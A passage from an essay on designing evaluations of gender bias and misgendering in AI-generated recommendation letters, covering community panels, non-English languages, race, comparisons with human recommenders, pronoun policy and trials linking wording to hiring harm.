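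A broader test also needs people to judge which remarks are needless or insulting. Subramonian and colleagues argue that the people most affected by misgendering should have a central part in choosing data, measures and methods. This makes practical sense because other readers can miss the kind of condescension that non-binary and trans readers noticed in ChatGPT's stories.

One objection is that no panel can speak for everyone, and the respondents to Dev and colleagues' survey were a narrow group. The researchers add that English terms such as "non-binary" do not accurately describe some identities, such as muxe in Oaxaca, Mexico. Participants may also disagree with each other, or favour measures that make models look bad, just as a company may favour ones that make its own model look good.

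These are reasons to recruit widely and pay people rather than leave the decisions to researchers alone. A panel could decide which remarks are harmful and review the requests before anyone generates a letter. Where its members disagree, the study could report both verdicts. The researchers would fix the statistical analysis before seeing the results.

### Other languages and other characteristics

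The design depends on English, where notes about a candidate can easily leave gender out. In a German test, researchers would have to choose a gendered or inclusive form for every job title, as Mewes and colleagues did, and a version with no stated gender might be impossible to write naturally. Estonian pronouns, by contrast, do not indicate gender, so researchers would have to signal it with names and words such as "woman".

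Translating the English test directly would make results easier to compare between languages, but it could miss the errors that matter most in each one. Designing a separate test with local speakers makes results somewhat harder to compare. For a school or employer that writes letters in German, catching the important errors in German is more useful than being able to compare results with other languages.

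Race raises a similar question, because using only names common among white Americans does not make a study race-neutral. Crossing five pronoun conditions with four racial groups makes 20 combinations. If the total stayed at 1,830 letters, each combination would have about 92. That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.41 standard deviations between two combinations, before correcting for multiple comparisons.

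A test of gender bias can also vary the ethnic associations of the names, using the same mix in each pronoun condition. This can reveal large combined effects of gender and ethnicity. Some researchers would rather test gender thoroughly first than test everything weakly, but this design hardly weakens the gender comparison. The same method works for age or disability. Smaller combined effects would need a larger study of their own.

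### Comparing the model with people

A test of generated letters can show that a model treats candidates differently by gender, but not whether a human recommender would do better. Real letters allow that comparison only for men and women. Even a large collection, such as the residency letters in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, records every applicant as male or female.

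Experienced recommenders could write letters from the same notes for comparison. If each letter took an hour, matching the full test would take 1,830 hours, so the human comparison would probably have to cover only two or three conditions. People who know they are in a study may also write more carefully than usual.

A department deciding whether to allow AI drafting needs to compare generated letters with letters people write, because those are the alternative and may contain the same errors. A developer deciding what to fix can do without the comparison, since misgendering candidates is a fault in the model whether or not people do it too.

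### Whether the letter should reveal gender

All five scores are designed for letters that refer to the candidate by pronoun, but a recommender could write "the candidate" throughout. This would prevent misgendering and make it harder for a reader to discriminate. It would also protect someone who uses *they* with friends but has not told an employer.

*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* gives a case against removing every gender cue, because doing so hides relevant experience and treats identity as something to switch off. Removing cues is also difficult in practice. The researchers considered replacing the letters' pronouns with *they* but decided it would disrupt the grammar.

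Neither policy suits everyone, so the recommender should ask the candidate which pronouns, if any, to use in this letter for these readers. A test could add a sixth condition in which the notes include a request not to reveal the candidate's gender. A letter without pronouns would then be correct, and "she" would be an error even if the candidate is a woman. In the other conditions, a model should not score better by avoiding pronouns that the candidate has asked for.

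### From wording to harm

Suppose the letters for candidates who use *they* turn out to be less agentic than those for candidates who use *he*. To find out whether this costs anyone a job, researchers could adapt the four-set trial described earlier:

| | Candidate uses *he* | Candidate uses *they* |
|---|---|---|
| Letter written for *he* | A | B |
| Letter written for *they* | C | D |

Comparing A with B isolates the effect of the pronoun, and comparing A with C isolates the effect of the wording. If the gap between B and D is larger than the gap between A and C, that would mean weak wording hurts candidates who use *they* more than it hurts the others.

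By the earlier estimate, detecting a small effect of wording could take about 6,300 ratings in each group, so researchers might use language models as readers in a pilot study. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), fourteen models rated how likeable people seemed from short profiles. One profile, of Alex Wilson, had versions that were identical except for the pronoun (*he*, *she* or *they*). A pilot like this would be quick to run, but it would not show how human selectors react.

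Some people will object that waiting for such a trial misplaces the burden of proof. A candidate whose reference letter calls xem "he" has already been harmed, whatever the selectors decide. Pronoun errors and needless remarks are therefore worth fixing as soon as a test finds them. The case for fixing a small gap in agency is weaker without evidence from readers.

A much smaller study could test whether readers can tell who *they* refers to. Researchers could show people a letter that says "They won the prize" and ask whether the candidate or the team won it. If 5% of readers got this wrong when the letter used *he* and 20% when it used *they*, about 75 readers in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A letter that failed this test would need clearer sentences, such as "Alex won the prize", even if every pronoun in it was correct.
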